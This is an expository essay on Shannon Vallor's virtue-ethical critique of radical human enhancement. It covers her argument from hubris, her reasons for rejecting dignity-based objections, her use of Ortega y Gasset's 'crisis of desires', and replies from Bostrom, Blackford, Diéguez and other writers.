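# Shannon Vallor on human enhancement, transhumanism and technomoral humility

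## What is the enhancement debate, and what does Vallor mean by technomoral humility?

Shannon Vallor is a philosopher of technology who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh. She previously taught at Santa Clara University and worked at Google as an AI ethicist. Her two main books are *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), which ends with a chapter on human enhancement, and *The AI Mirror* (2024), which applies some of the same concerns to AI. She doubts whether people now have the wisdom and humility to know which changes to the human body or mind would be improvements, but she is not hostile to technology and does not think such changes are wrong in themselves.

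### Enhancement, its advocates and its critics

Human enhancement is the use of biomedical or other technology to raise human capacities above what health requires. The standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) include cosmetic surgery, doping in sport, drugs that improve memory or mood, and genetic or neurological interventions to lengthen life or add new senses. Whether something counts as enhancement depends on how people use it. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. The distinction can be hard to make. Vaccination, for example, may raise resistance to disease above the normal level, yet almost everyone regards it as ordinary medicine.

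Radical enhancement takes human capacities far beyond any level humans have had. Benjamin Huff, reviewing Vallor's 2016 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives genome editing and brain-computer interfaces (devices that link the brain to a machine) as the examples at issue in her last chapter. Both also have medical uses. Editing a gene to cure an inherited disease is treatment, whereas editing embryos so that the adults they become remember everything they read would be radical enhancement, if it were possible.

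Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome basic human limits, with posthuman life as a possible goal. A posthuman is a being whose body or mind has changed so much that it is no longer clearly human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives one of the clearest defences of transhumanism in *Transhumanist Values* (2003). He starts by comparing us with chimpanzees, which lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions or philosophy. Our own brains may likewise be unable to grasp some extremely valuable ways of living, and Bostrom argues that this possibility gives us a reason to explore them.

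Bostrom denies that this means giving up our present values for alien ones. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are the things you would wish to desire if you knew them fully and were thinking as clearly as you could. On that theory, some posthuman goods might already be among our values, although we cannot yet appreciate them.

The view is politically liberal. It holds that because people disagree about what would improve them, each person should choose which enhancements to use, if any. Bostrom cites the eugenics movement as a reason to distrust central plans to improve people. He thinks everyone should ideally have the chance to become posthuman, and he makes safety from existential catastrophe a condition of the whole project. If that condition is met, he wants to proceed quickly, because about 150,000 people die every day without having had that chance.

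Transhumanists also recognise the need for wisdom. Bostrom writes of "the limitations of our current wisdom" and asks for a readiness to revise assumptions. In *The Transhumanist Declaration*, whose present version the organisation Humanity+ adopted in 2009, Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) concede that "not all change is progress" and put better human foresight and wisdom among the urgent priorities. Their disagreement with Vallor is narrower than it first looks, and is partly about when we need to become wiser. Bostrom hopes we can do so along the way, through education, public debate, memory drugs and AI. Vallor thinks, as Huff summarises her, that we need to put much more wisdom into identifying our goals before we can decide well about the means.

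Bioconservatives, on the other side of the debate, hold that radical enhancement threatens something valuable in human nature or dignity. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) lists Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and Bill McKibben among them. Bostrom opposes their view but gives a recognisable account of their main worry, which is that these technologies might dehumanise us, perhaps by eroding something that is hard to put into words or include in a cost-benefit analysis. Many of them want broad bans. Vallor shares some of their unease about radical enhancement but bases it on a different argument, the argument from hubris, which is an objection to overconfidence in our ability to remake ourselves well.

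### Virtue ethics and an opaque future

That argument depends on virtue ethics, one of the three families into which philosophers commonly sort moral theories. *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (Gorichanaz, 2022) briefly explains how they differ. Deontologists judge an action by rules and duties, consequentialists judge it by its outcomes, and virtue ethicists look at the qualities of the person who acts. Virtues such as courage and honesty are not fixed at birth; people develop them through practice. They also depend on practical wisdom, or prudence, which is the cultivated ability to judge what is worth doing in a particular case and how to do it. For example, a person who runs at every danger without practical wisdom is foolhardy rather than courageous.

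Vallor draws on three old ethical traditions, the Aristotelian, the Confucian and the Buddhist. They differ deeply about what a good life contains, but all three hold that people can train their own character, and she finds seven elements of that training in each. These include habituation (becoming good by repeatedly acting well), examining one's own conduct, paying attention to what matters morally in a situation, and prudential judgment.

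Vallor chooses this family over the other two because foresight is difficult. In *Envisioning the Good Life in the 21st Century and Beyond*, the introduction to *Technology and the Virtues*, Vallor (2016) uses the term "acute technosocial opacity" for our growing inability to foresee how technology will change the conditions of life. Predicting how people will use a technology and how it will affect them is much harder than predicting the technology itself. Her example is "The Veldt", Ray Bradbury's 1950 story about a family in a fully automated house. Bradbury got the smart home roughly right, and also the children who fly into a rage at the thought of losing their electronic amusements. But the mother complains that the house has left her too little to do and too much time to think, which is not a complaint one hears from parents with smartphones.

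Vallor argues that ethics needs foresight because even a timeless principle motivates people only when they can picture how following it would make life better. Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha could assume that they and their children would face much the same moral situations all their lives. We can't assume this, and she thinks modern moral theories are often less suited to our situation than the ancient ones.

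Under Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the best-known principle in deontology, you should act on a principle only if you could will that everyone in relevantly similar circumstances act on it. If you cannot will a world in which everyone lies to save trouble, it is wrong for you to lie to save trouble. Vallor imagines a dutiful Kantian who must ask whether she can will a future in which all humans use biomedical technology to transform their genes, minds and bodies. She would first have to know which parts of ourselves we would change, how, and with what long-term results. She does not know, for instance, whether we would end up "improving or degrading our own ability to reason morally". This is the most awkward unknown for a Kantian because the test relies on moral reasoning, and she would have to endorse a world without knowing whether the people in it could still apply the test.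 Gorichanaz gives a more everyday example of someone in 2005 trying to decide whether the whole world ought to join Facebook.

A Kantian could reply that the categorical imperative applies to the principle behind an act, and that we can reject some principles without predicting how the technology will turn out. For example, if every parent enhances a child to put that child ahead of the others, the advantage disappears. So Vallor's argument does not seem to defeat every Kantian judgment about enhancement. It is much stronger against attempts to approve or condemn a whole enhanced future in advance.

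According to utilitarianism, the main form of consequentialism, we should choose whatever promises the greatest happiness for all those affected. Vallor thinks nobody can calculate this, because technologies could develop in too many ways for anyone to attach reliable probabilities to the outcomes. The outcomes also depend on the combined choices of many groups and on how the technologies interact with one another and with institutions. She observes that nanomedicine or geoengineering might either prevent or cause what the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu call "Ultimate Harm", the permanent end of worthwhile life on this planet, and nobody knows enough to work out the odds. John Stuart Mill, one of the founders of utilitarianism, thought that people could rely on centuries of accumulated experience about what makes for happiness, but that experience comes from an environment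 that is now changing.

A utilitarian might answer that a rough estimate of the consequences is better than none, and that anyone deciding whether to fund a gene-editing trial will make one, openly or not. Vallor does not deny that consequences matter. She explicitly offers virtue ethics as a strategy for coping with opacity, not a solution to it, and compares the technomoral virtues to "a blind man's cane". She hopes that people of trained character will notice when a situation has changed and adjust, whereas people following a fixed rule would carry on.

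As evidence for that hope, Vallor (2017), in *Technology and the Virtues: a Response to My Critics*, cites the long history and robustness of Buddhism, which she takes to show the enduring force of moral cultivation as a practical ideal. This is some evidence, but by her own account the classical traditions developed among people who could expect fairly stable conditions, and what worked for them may work less well when conditions keep changing. She partly accepts this, writing that if social life changes too fast, people may struggle to form any stable moral habits, and that innovation should then leave room for habits to form.

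### Humility among the twelve virtues

Vallor uses the term "technomoral virtues" for familiar virtues adapted to life with fast-changing technology. She lists twelve: courage, honesty, justice, self-control, humility, care, empathy, civility, magnanimity, flexibility, perspective and technomoral wisdom. Huff points out that these differ in kind. Courage and honesty concern particular sorts of good and evil, while an Aristotelian might see flexibility and perspective as features of any virtue. Humility, as Vallor defines it, arguably belongs with these broader traits because it bears on almost any judgment about a new technology.

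Vallor's section on humility in her 2016 book is subtitled "Knowing What We Do Not Know", and her definition there has three parts. The first is recognition of the real limits of our technological knowledge and ability. For example, a geneticist who can alter a gene to strengthen one trait may not know what else that gene does. The second is reverence and wonder at the universe's continuing power to surprise and confound us. This goes further than admitting ignorance, because someone can admit ignorance and still regard it as a temporary nuisance. Vallor wants people to expect surprises and to feel something like respect when they come.

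The third part is giving up what Vallor calls "blind faith", the belief that new technology must "inevitably" bring people mastery over their environment. The words "blind" and "inevitably" limit what has to be given up. Someone who drops this faith can still think, on good evidence, that a particular drug or implant will work, and can still want it. Humility in this sense rules out no technology in advance. The definition directly covers only mastery over our environment, but Vallor extends it to mastery over ourselves in the chapter on enhancement, where people hope to control their own nature.

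Vallor rejected the philosopher Howard Curzer's description of her view as "rather pessimistic". She replied that optimism and pessimism are not the only options, and that throughout the book she had urged people to embrace technology actively and design it better. In her applied chapters, including the one on biomedical enhancement, she discusses uses of technology that could help people flourish as well as uses that worry her. In the introduction, she writes that to be against technology is "in some sense to be antihuman", because humans have always engineered their worlds.

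Humility alone is not enough to decide what to do. A person who is acutely aware of human ignorance but has no other virtue might refuse every new treatment. Technomoral wisdom, the last virtue on Vallor's list, is the condition of someone who has brought the other eleven together and exercises them with good judgment. Such a person needs humility to recognize the limits of human knowledge, and prudence and courage to decide despite them, because refusing an enhancement is also a choice with consequences that nobody can fully foresee.

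### How new is the problem?

Vallor's case relies on the claim that our situation is new, and Huff thinks she sometimes overstates this. He argues that technology has always shaped human activity and character. Steering a canoe by the stars is very different from flying on a commercial airliner, and people show courage differently in the two. The shift from farms to factories transformed families and communities and made virtue harder to cultivate long before the information age. But he accepts that the pace of change has now become a major feature of moral life.

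Vallor anticipated something like this, and she accepts a good part of it. Her introduction traces the tie between tools and morals back to hand axes, and mentions that the bow and arrow let people kill human rivals from a safe distance. She admits that libraries are full of books that wrongly announced a great break in history, and jokes that scholars keep a toolkit for such claims that should be labeled "Break Glass In Case of Moral Panic". But she replies that sometimes things really do change. The technologies of the last half century have made nations dependent on one another, and have spread information and values between them, to an unprecedented degree. Our combined choices now affect people on the other side of the planet and generations not yet born.

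This shows a change of scale more clearly than a change in how far ahead people can see. A weaver in 1810 could not foresee the factory town either, and Mill grew up during that upheaval. If Huff is right, Vallor's claim to special urgency is weaker, but her argument against rules and calculation is largely unaffected. That argument depends on the future being opaque, and it matters little whether it has been so for twenty years or two centuries.

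Radical enhancement may be the case where the claim of novelty is strongest. Factories and airliners changed people's circumstances but left their basic moral psychology much as it was. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford argues that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judge the decision to enhance. This is a difficulty for Vallor too, because she writes that the technomoral virtues must stay consistent with the basic moral psychology of our species. In her reply to Curzer, she acknowledges that genetic or other enhancements could destabilise human nature so much that virtue traditions could no longer take that psychology for granted.

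## Why does Vallor object to radical enhancement on grounds of humility and not of dignity?

Vallor thinks human dignity is the wrong basis for objecting to radical enhancement, though people who are uneasy about it often say it would violate that dignity. In *Knowing What to Wish For*, an article in the philosophy journal *Techné*, Vallor (2011) examined how bioconservatives use dignity to argue against transhumanist proposals. She concluded that their appeals contain a hidden tension that makes them incoherent and ultimately unpersuasive. She offered them what she considered a better argument, which accuses the advocates of radical enhancement of hubris. She returned to this argument in the last chapter of her 2016 book, in a section titled "Technomoral Humility, Wisdom, and the Argument from Hubris".

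### The trouble with dignity

The force of an objection based on dignity depends on which sense of the word the critic has in mind. Bostrom (2008) distinguishes several in *Dignity and Enhancement*, and two matter most here. The first, human dignity, is the ground of a person's full moral status. People often assume that all normal human persons have it equally, and Kant, who based it on the capacity for reason and moral agency, held that nobody can have more or less of it. The second, dignity as a quality, is a kind of excellence, of being worthy or noble, that people have in different degrees. Bostrom draws here on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated this quality with composure, restraint and self-contained serenity, and thought that cats have a good deal of it.

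Bostrom's distinction helps show how an appeal to dignity can undermine itself. A bioconservative who warns that enhancement will cost us our dignity usually wants dignity to be something every human being has, since otherwise it would not matter so much morally, but it also has to be something a drug or an implant could take away. Take the adult who grew from an edited embryo and remembers everything she reads. She can still reason, make promises and feel guilty about breaking them, so on Kant's account she has the same dignity as everyone else, and the warning is unfounded. The bioconservative might reply that she has lost something subtler, perhaps a kind of composure or depth. But dignity in that sense comes in degrees, unenhanced people already differ widely in it, and few bioconservatives would conclude that an anxious person has a lower moral status than a calm one.

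A critic could instead tie equal dignity to membership of the human species, which a posthuman might lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this biological sense of "human" from the ethical sense, in which a human is a subject who has rights and duties and deserves respect. The critic would have to explain why the biology matters morally if a posthuman can still reason and feel. Bostrom proposes a concept of dignity wide enough to include many possible posthumans.

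Dignity as a quality does not favour either side of the debate. Bostrom argues that better self-control or concentration would raise it, whereas a much greater capacity for compassion might lower it by upsetting a person's composure. That would depend on the rest of the person's character, and he cites the biblical account of Jesus's life as an example of great compassion combined with great dignity. Losing some of this quality might also be worth accepting, because dignity in this sense is only one virtue among many. So a critic would have to judge whether each enhancement makes a person better overall, which cannot be decided from its effect on dignity alone.

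A bioconservative can avoid the tension by keeping to one sense of dignity. Charles Rubin does this in The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008). He argues that Kolnai would almost certainly have opposed transhumanism, because for Kolnai dignity lies in how we come to terms with things we neither chose nor made. Posthumans who could reshape themselves and their surroundings at will would have no such things to come to terms with. This position seems coherent, so Vallor's charge probably does not hold against every appeal to dignity. But the position concerns how admirable posthuman lives would be and does not affect anyone's moral status. It also works best against nearly all-powerful posthumans, since someone with a perfect memory and a lifespan of 150 years would still have plenty of bad luck to endure.

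### The argument from hubris

In a passage quoted in *Supplementing Virtue* (Willows, 2017), Bostrom lists "the Greek concept of hubris" among the origins of bioconservatism, along with ancient taboos and the Luddite revolt. Hubris in the old sense is an offence against the gods or the natural order, so a secular liberal has little reason to worry about it. Vallor instead starts from Aristotle's account of prudence and uses it to challenge transhumanists' assumptions about what is worth wanting.

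Her approach also differs from Leon Kass's. He holds that repugnance can express deep wisdom and should guide our choices about enhancement. *Reasons reflection and repugnance* argues against Kass that wise people trust their intuitions over reflection only when training and experience have developed those intuitions, and that epistemic humility is more central to wisdom. An argument from prudence fits this view better than it fits Kass's, because it requires critics of enhancement to give reasons too.

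The following is a reconstruction of the argument, and neither the numbering nor the wording is Vallor's.

1. A change to human beings is an improvement only relative to some end worth having.
2. Recognising which ends are worth having, in particular circumstances, takes practical wisdom.
3. Radical enhancement demands more practical wisdom than ordinary choices do, because we cannot foresee how it will change the conditions of life.
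4. We do not now have that much practical wisdom.
5. So pursuing radical enhancement aggressively now is hubris, because it shows more confidence in our judgment than we have earned.

Almost everyone can accept premise 1. Willows, a theologian, points out that health, long life and a reliable memory are all valuable but that none is an ultimate good. We want them because they help us to live well, and sometimes they might not. He quotes Francis Fukuyama's question about transhumanists: "do they really comprehend ultimate human goods?" In *Can Technology Make You Better?*, Sarewitz (2011) similarly argues that continual improvement in what individuals can do need not produce broad human progress.

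Premise 2 relies on Aristotle's distinction between practical wisdom and cleverness, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. Researchers could learn how to double people's working memory through cleverness, but knowing whether, when and for whom this would be worth doing takes practical wisdom, which more laboratory work will not give them.

Russell Blackford is sympathetic to radical enhancement, but his argument supports premise 3. He starts from L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches you something you could not learn without going through it and changes the standards by which you judge it. Becoming a parent is an example. Blackford says people manage such choices all the time because they have watched other parents and their present values include some openness to change.

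There are no role models, mentors or self-help books for radical enhancement. Blackford borrows Agnes Callard's contrast between aspiration, such as training to be a doctor, and adventure, such as a young American setting off around Europe to "find herself". He thinks radical enhancement can at present only be an adventure, and a risky one. It is "doubly unknown" because it would transform us and nobody has yet seen such a transformation.

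Premise 4 is a claim about people today, for which Vallor draws on José Ortega y Gasset's critique of technological mass culture. It is the premise that transhumanists have most reason to contest. Blackford would contest part of it. He thinks we can only choose by our current desires and values, and that by those values it is reasonable to be dissatisfied with ageing, for example. We function near our peak for only about two decades and then decline into frailty and dependence, and nobody needs rare wisdom to see that this is bad.

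Vallor could answer that people can know that frailty is bad and still be far from knowing that a society of 300-year-olds would be good. But Blackford's point seems to limit her argument, which is weaker against attempts to preserve capacities people already have and value than against attempts to add new ones or remove old ones.

The step to the conclusion also needs care, because a lack of wisdom is not in itself hubris. A surgeon who tries a new operation, tells the patient the odds and stops when things go badly may be ignorant of a great deal without being arrogant. Bostrom openly admits that our wisdom is limited, so to accuse him of hubris, Vallor has to show that the pace he recommends is inconsistent with this admission. It is therefore important that the 2011 article is directed specifically at "aggressive development" of enhancement technologies.

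### Free for what?

Transhumanists often describe enhancement as liberation. Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) traces the idea to Clynes and Kline, who coined the word "cyborg" with space travel in mind. Modern transhumanists share their view that our biology leaves us unfree, and want technology to release us from the limits that evolution happened to set. According to Benjamin Huff's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Vallor responds in her chapter on enhancement by noting how widely people think about these choices in terms of radical freedom and asking, with Nietzsche, what we wish to be free *for*.

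Someone who no longer needs to sleep gains about eight hours a day. Whether this is good for her depends on whether, for example, she spends them learning the cello or her employer makes her work longer.

A liberal transhumanist can reply that society does not have to answer Nietzsche's question, because each person can answer it for herself. We let people marry, emigrate and have children without testing their practical wisdom. This reply is strong when adults make changes that mainly affect themselves, weaker when parents choose for an embryo, and weaker still when people enhance themselves to keep up with competitors. For example, if half the lawyers in a city take an enhancement that removes the need for sleep, the other half will find it hard to decline it.

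Some transhumanists offer an answer for everyone. Blackford discusses Ted Chu, who asks in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014) what a happy and prosperous humanity is for. Chu answers that we should create "cosmic beings" to carry evolution forward across the universe, and that peace and happiness are worth pursuing only as steps towards this. Blackford can find no reason for anyone to adopt such a purpose unless it serves values they already have. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, Vaccari (2019) similarly rejects posthumanity as a goal, calling it an unintelligible concept with no moral force. Blackford and Vaccari find this kind of answer unconvincing, and the liberal view leaves the question to individuals. This suggests that Vallor is right to press the question, though it doesn't prove that a good answer is impossible.

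### An illustration: the grief implant

As an example that is not Vallor's, suppose a company develops a brain implant that prevents grief. People who have it remember their dead and talk about them fondly, but do not suffer. In trials they sleep better, return to work within days and report being more satisfied with their lives.

These results show that the implant is an improvement only if sleep, work and satisfaction are what matter (premise 1). The implant is as welcome as an anaesthetic if grief is only pain, but if grief is part of loving someone, or how people come to understand what they have lost, the implant takes away something they had reason to keep. Grief is probably some of both, in proportions that vary from case to case. A widower who still cannot get out of bed after three years needs help, and for him the implant may be treatment. A woman who wants to feel nothing at her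 father's funeral because she has a product launch that week is in a different position. Telling such cases apart takes practical wisdom (premise 2).

Now suppose that parents start having the implant fitted in newborns, and that within two generations hardly anyone grieves. Nobody can say how this would affect the way people care for one another, or their willingness to start wars (premise 3). Asking the users would not help much. They would probably say they were glad to have the implant, but they would be judging by standards it had helped to form. A person could therefore think a government overconfident for planning to give the implant to every baby in the next ten years, without thinking the implant is bad.

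Bostrom considers the related case of a person who stays calm under stress only because she takes the antidepressant Paxil. He thinks we may come to regard the calm as truly hers if she chooses the drug for herself, takes it consistently and does so in keeping with her deepest wishes. This is a sensible test of authenticity, and the widower might pass it. But newborns have no deepest wishes yet, and an adult can make an authentic choice that is also foolish. Vallor turns to prudence because dignity and authenticity don't address whether the thing chosen was worth choosing.

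### Does the argument prove too much?

Education changes people's minds and values, often permanently, and nobody foresaw the effects of mass literacy. Medicine has roughly doubled life expectancy in many countries with equally little foresight. If the argument from hubris were also a reason to object to education and medicine, most people would take that as grounds to reject it.

The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* quotes the philosopher Michael Sandel, a well-known critic of enhancement. Sandel asks whether the virtues were more evident a century ago, when the average lifespan was 48 rather than 78, and whether that would be a reason to wish for shorter lives. Blackford suggests that our ancestors' lack of foresight was sometimes lucky. If they could have predicted the decline of many sexual taboos, they might have prevented it, and many of us are glad they did not.

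Vallor has a partial answer. Teachers and doctors usually work towards ends that people have long experience of, such as literacy and health, and they can see how earlier pupils and patients turned out. They can also correct mistakes, as when a school changes its curriculum after a bad year. But this makes the difference between medicine and radical enhancement one of degree, and the argument as reconstructed does not establish when a choice demands more wisdom than we have. Willows doubts that there is a clear line between transhumanist technologies and ordinary ones, and asks why we should accept caffeine but not modafinil, a drug some people take to stay alert. Enhancements also differ so much in method and purpose that, as Stoner (2020) says, it would be surprising if a single argument applied to all of them.

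The argument mostly doesn't apply to small, reversible changes. A student who takes modafinil before an exam may be unwise, but she can stop next week, and plenty of people can tell her what it was like. Blackford follows the philosopher Nicholas Agar in separating radical enhancement from moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities within or close to what is currently possible for humans. Becoming as fast as today's champions would be moderate enhancement, while running like a cheetah would be radical. Premise 3 is plausible for the cheetah case but much less so for the champion case. The exception is small changes that many people make at once, since these can add up to a large change that nobody decided on.

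Vallor's argument is most naturally read as "not yet" rather than "never", because premise 4 concerns what we lack now. But it is hard to know when the waiting should end. The argument includes no threshold, and a society that needs wisdom to judge whether it is wise enough could put the decision off for ever. For people who hope to escape ageing, an indefinite delay would have the same effect as a permanent refusal.

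A pill seems unlikely to give us prudence either. Willows reviews drugs that affect moral behaviour, such as citalopram, an antidepressant that made people less willing to harm someone else in a real economic transaction. He argues that such drugs may remove some obstacles to virtue but appear unable to create or improve prudence. For example, a judge who could not bear to harm anyone might be worse at sentencing.

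Blackford's proposal is more promising. He wants moderate enhancement to come before radical enhancement, with people taking stock and making fresh decisions along the way. Those who took each step would be role models for those taking the next. This seems compatible with most of what Vallor wants, and it gives "not yet" a practical meaning.

It has a weakness that follows from his own account of transformative choice. If each step slightly changes people's values, they could approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Blackford may not mind, because he doesn't think our values have to stay the same. Vallor has more reason to mind, because on her view it matters whether the new values are wise.

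### Did the ancients want us to become gods?

Another objection is that Vallor bases her case for restraint on Aristotle and ancient ethics, although some ancient philosophers urged people to go beyond the human condition. Crooked Timber's *Radically Transformative Virtue Ethics* (2019) proposes that transhumanism is itself a virtue ethics, because it offers an answer to the question of what sort of people there should be. On this view, only out of habit do we reserve the name "virtue ethics" for conservative answers.

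Malanowski and Baima (2022), in *Human Nature and Aspiring the Divine*, supply the historical evidence. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates says that we should become as like god as possible. Aristotle, near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, rejects the advice "Human you are, think human thoughts" and recommends the life of contemplation because it is the most divine life open to us. Plotinus, the leading Neoplatonist, wanted people to leave behind even the life of the good citizen and live like the gods. Malanowski and Baima conclude that these philosophers and the transhumanists share a "radical transformation thesis", which holds that humans must change radically to become their best selves. They compare us to a novice bodybuilder, who already has some of the champion's qualities and must develop them while shedding the habits of the couch potato.

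This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that wanting to be more than human is arrogant in itself. It is a weaker reply to Vallor, whose complaint is about wisdom. Socrates explains in the same passage that one becomes like god by becoming just and pious, with wisdom, so for him wisdom is part of the transformation from the start. Malanowski and Baima also concede much of a criticism by the philosopher Susan Levin. She argues that for Plato real understanding includes knowing what a thing is good for, whereas transhumanists often treat intelligence as the speed and power of information processing. Malanowski and Baima agree that most ancient philosophers would find this view of intelligence superficial, and that those who sought likeness to god would have rejected a merely technological solution to serious ethical problems. But they deny that transhumanists neglect human flourishing, and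 point out that much transhumanist literature is about why enhancement would promote it.

The objection leaves Vallor with a problem, though. Aristotle, on whom she draws, ranks contemplation above the practical virtues, so a transhumanist can use him to argue that we should be free *for* understanding. An enhancement would then be good if it removed bodily obstacles to thought. Plotinus, who hoped to strip away fear and bodily desire, might well have welcomed the grief implant, while a modern Aristotelian who values friendship and family life would probably be appalled by it. If the traditions disagree this much about which parts of us are defects, a wise person in one may recommend an enhancement that a wise person in another would forbid. Vallor accepts that conceptions of the good life differ and cannot all be reconciled. That makes it harder to say what we would choose if we had the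 wisdom we lack, but it is also another reason not to hurry.

### Is Vallor a pessimist about technology?

Some readers, such as Curzer in *Yesterday's virtue ethicists meet tomorrow's high tech* (2018), find Vallor's whole approach gloomy. Damien Williams is more sympathetic, but in *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* (2018) he finds places where she slips into the pessimism, utopianism or determinism that she criticises in others. He is left with a sense that these technologies are terrifying by nature and that we can only rein them in.

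Vallor replied to Curzer that a real pessimist would not have bothered to write the book, or would have used it to tell people to avoid technological advances. She thinks biomedical enhancement can help people flourish if they design and use it "under the right conditions" and with enough skill and moral wisdom. Similarly, she calls Curzer's expectation that care robots will increase human caring a real and welcome possibility, but says we cannot assume it, because the outcome will depend on the virtues of the people who design, use and regulate the robots.

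Vallor is not pessimistic about technology, then, though the charge fits her view of people a little better. If good enhancement depends on moral wisdom, and premise 4 is true, then the most ambitious kinds are out of reach for now, however good the technology becomes, because the people who would choose them don't have enough of that wisdom.

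## Why does Vallor think we may not know what to wish for, and could we learn?

The argument from hubris depends most on the claim that people today lack the practical wisdom to choose good ends for radical enhancement. Vallor draws much of her support for this claim from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset (1883–1955), who lectured on technology in 1933 and published the lectures as *Meditación de la técnica* in 1939. Ortega thought that a rich technological society can leave its members able to do almost anything but with little idea what to do.

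### Ortega and the crisis of desires

In an English translation, *The Reading Selection from "Meditación de la técna"*, Ortega argues that people differ from everything else in the universe because they have to decide what to be and then work at becoming it. A stone or a bull is already what it is just by existing. "Man, whether he wants to or not, must make himself," he writes. The Spanish verb is *autofabricarse*, the source of the term autofabrication. He mainly means making a life, not a body. Each of us is a "novelist of himself" who thinks up a character and tries to live as one, and even someone who plagiarises the plot has to choose to do so.

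People need technology because the world resists their plans. Diéguez Lucena (2009), in *Thinking About Technology, But… in Ortega's or in Heidegger's Style?*, explains that for Ortega the main purpose of technology is to live well, since animal instinct would have been enough for survival. People use it to build an "over-nature" on top of nature, in which they can feel at home.

What counts as living well depends on the life a person has in mind. Ortega compares the English gentleman, the Spanish hidalgo (a minor nobleman) and the Buddhist bodhisattva. The gentleman develops technology, the hidalgo prefers to cut his needs to a minimum, and the bodhisattva, who wants to dissolve his individuality, develops techniques for the body and mind. In each case the person's idea of how to live comes first and the technology serves it. Diéguez Lucena writes that technology "helps us live" but "cannot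 provide us with goals for life".

Ortega feared that people were losing the ability to supply the goals. His main example, quoted in *La acción tecnológica desde la perspectiva orteguiana* (Diéguez, 2014), is a newly rich man who can afford whatever he wants and discovers that he does not want anything in particular. So he looks at what other people want, and starts by buying a car, a player piano and a phonograph. Ortega called this a "crisis of desires" and suspected that abundance makes it worse, because someone who could be anything has trouble being something definite.

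### How good is the evidence?

In her 2011 article, Vallor uses Ortega to suggest that people "may increasingly lack" the virtues they need "to identify and authentically choose" ends worth pursuing with technology. She returns to the idea in her 2016 chapter on enhancement, in a section titled "A Crisis of Moral Wishing".

Identifying a worthy end and choosing it authentically are different abilities, and Ortega's rich man most obviously lacks the second. His wishes are borrowed, but they could still be good. A child may want to learn to read only because everyone else in the class is learning, and that is still an excellent wish. People can also form bad wishes on their own, as when a man has dreamed since boyhood of outliving his enemies. So the crisis of desires is evidence that many people's wishes are unexamined, but only indirect evidence that they are unwise. Vallor can link the two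 problems by arguing that people who never practise forming their own aims will be poor judges of aims. This is plausible, especially for a virtue ethicist, but Ortega's example doesn't establish it.

Vallor's later examples concern a lack of self-control, which is slightly different from not knowing what to wish for. In her reply to her critics, she argues that mobile phones, which offer games, pornography, news and the office at any hour, test people's self-control more severely than the devices they replaced. That is probably true, but a father who answers work emails at dinner usually knows that he shouldn't, and he may have a good idea of what dinner with his children ought to be like.

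The word "increasingly" is the hardest part to support. In her introduction to the 2016 book, Vallor asks whether the short history of digital culture has been one of improvement or decline, and thinks our situation defies a coherent answer. If we can't tell that, we can't easily tell whether prudence is in decline either. But the argument from hubris still works without a decline, as long as people are about as wise as they ever were and radical enhancement requires more wisdom of them, which is easier to believe.

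Ortega's diagnosis also fits some people better than others. Bostrom and other committed transhumanists know what they want, and they are unlikely to have copied it from the people around them. A follower of Ortega might answer that long life, good memory and sharp senses are useful in almost any life, so someone can want ever more of them without having a plan for their life. This may be true of some enthusiasts, but not of a historian who wants another forty years to finish her work on the Ottoman navy. Ortega's diagnosis is more likely to fit later customers, who would ask for whatever was popular.

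### Diéguez's alternative

Diéguez also worries about a genetic supermarket in which parents choose their children's traits under pressure from fashion or social demands. They might want children who are better suited to war or sport, who can tolerate the toxins in their food, or who look good in the media. People would then no longer know what to want for themselves or for the bodies and minds of others.

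Diéguez replies to transhumanism without appealing to a fixed human nature, which Ortega denied. Ortega even wrote that man is infinitely plastic and can be made into whatever one likes, and defences of transhumanism have sometimes mentioned him. Diéguez accepts that there is no human essence or special dignity to protect. He argues that the purpose of technology is human well-being, and that an enhancement is acceptable if it leaves people freer to create an authentic human life.

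By this standard he accepts pacemakers, implants and gene therapy, including heritable changes that remove severe diseases. He is also sympathetic to genetic changes that would improve life in old age. He asks for much more justification before anyone adds abilities humans have never had, such as ultraviolet vision or echolocation. He rejects the deliberate pursuit of posthumans, and cannot imagine the last Neanderthals celebrating their replacement by a superior species. He thinks technology should adapt the world to people, and redesigning our bodies to suit a polluted Earth or another planet would do the reverse.

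The argument from technology's purpose seems weak, since people often find new purposes for old practices. Writing began largely as bookkeeping, and nobody thinks poets misuse it. Diéguez's other limit on self-making is also doubtful. He follows the Ortega scholar José Lasaga, who takes Ortega's remark that our only limit is the past to cover our biology as well as our history. But just before that remark, Ortega describes people who try one way of life, discover its drawbacks and plan the next one to avoid them. On this account, we mainly learn from the past what we will not be again, and a transhumanist who has watched her parents grow old could accept that.

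Diéguez does, however, show how someone with Ortega's concerns can judge particular enhancements, while Vallor's argument gives only a general reason to wait. His results may need some adjustment. A zoologist who has studied dolphins for thirty years would know what to do with echolocation. A couple who want their son to be ten centimetres taller because the neighbours' sons are tall have no project that the extra height would serve. If the crisis of desires is the problem, the couple's wish is more worrying, even though the zoologist's enhancement is much stranger.

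### Could technology supply the missing virtue?

If people lack the virtue to use enhancement well, perhaps someone should enhance their virtue. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have defended this idea, and Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* summarises their case before criticising it. Persson and Savulescu argue that a small minority of people want to cause mass destruction, for example with nuclear or biological weapons, and that doing irreversible harm is much easier than doing enough good to offset it. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the growth of scientific knowledge and so make such a disaster more likely. They conclude that nobody should pursue cognitive enhancement without also pursuing research into moral enhancement, which they consider urgent and plausibly a duty.

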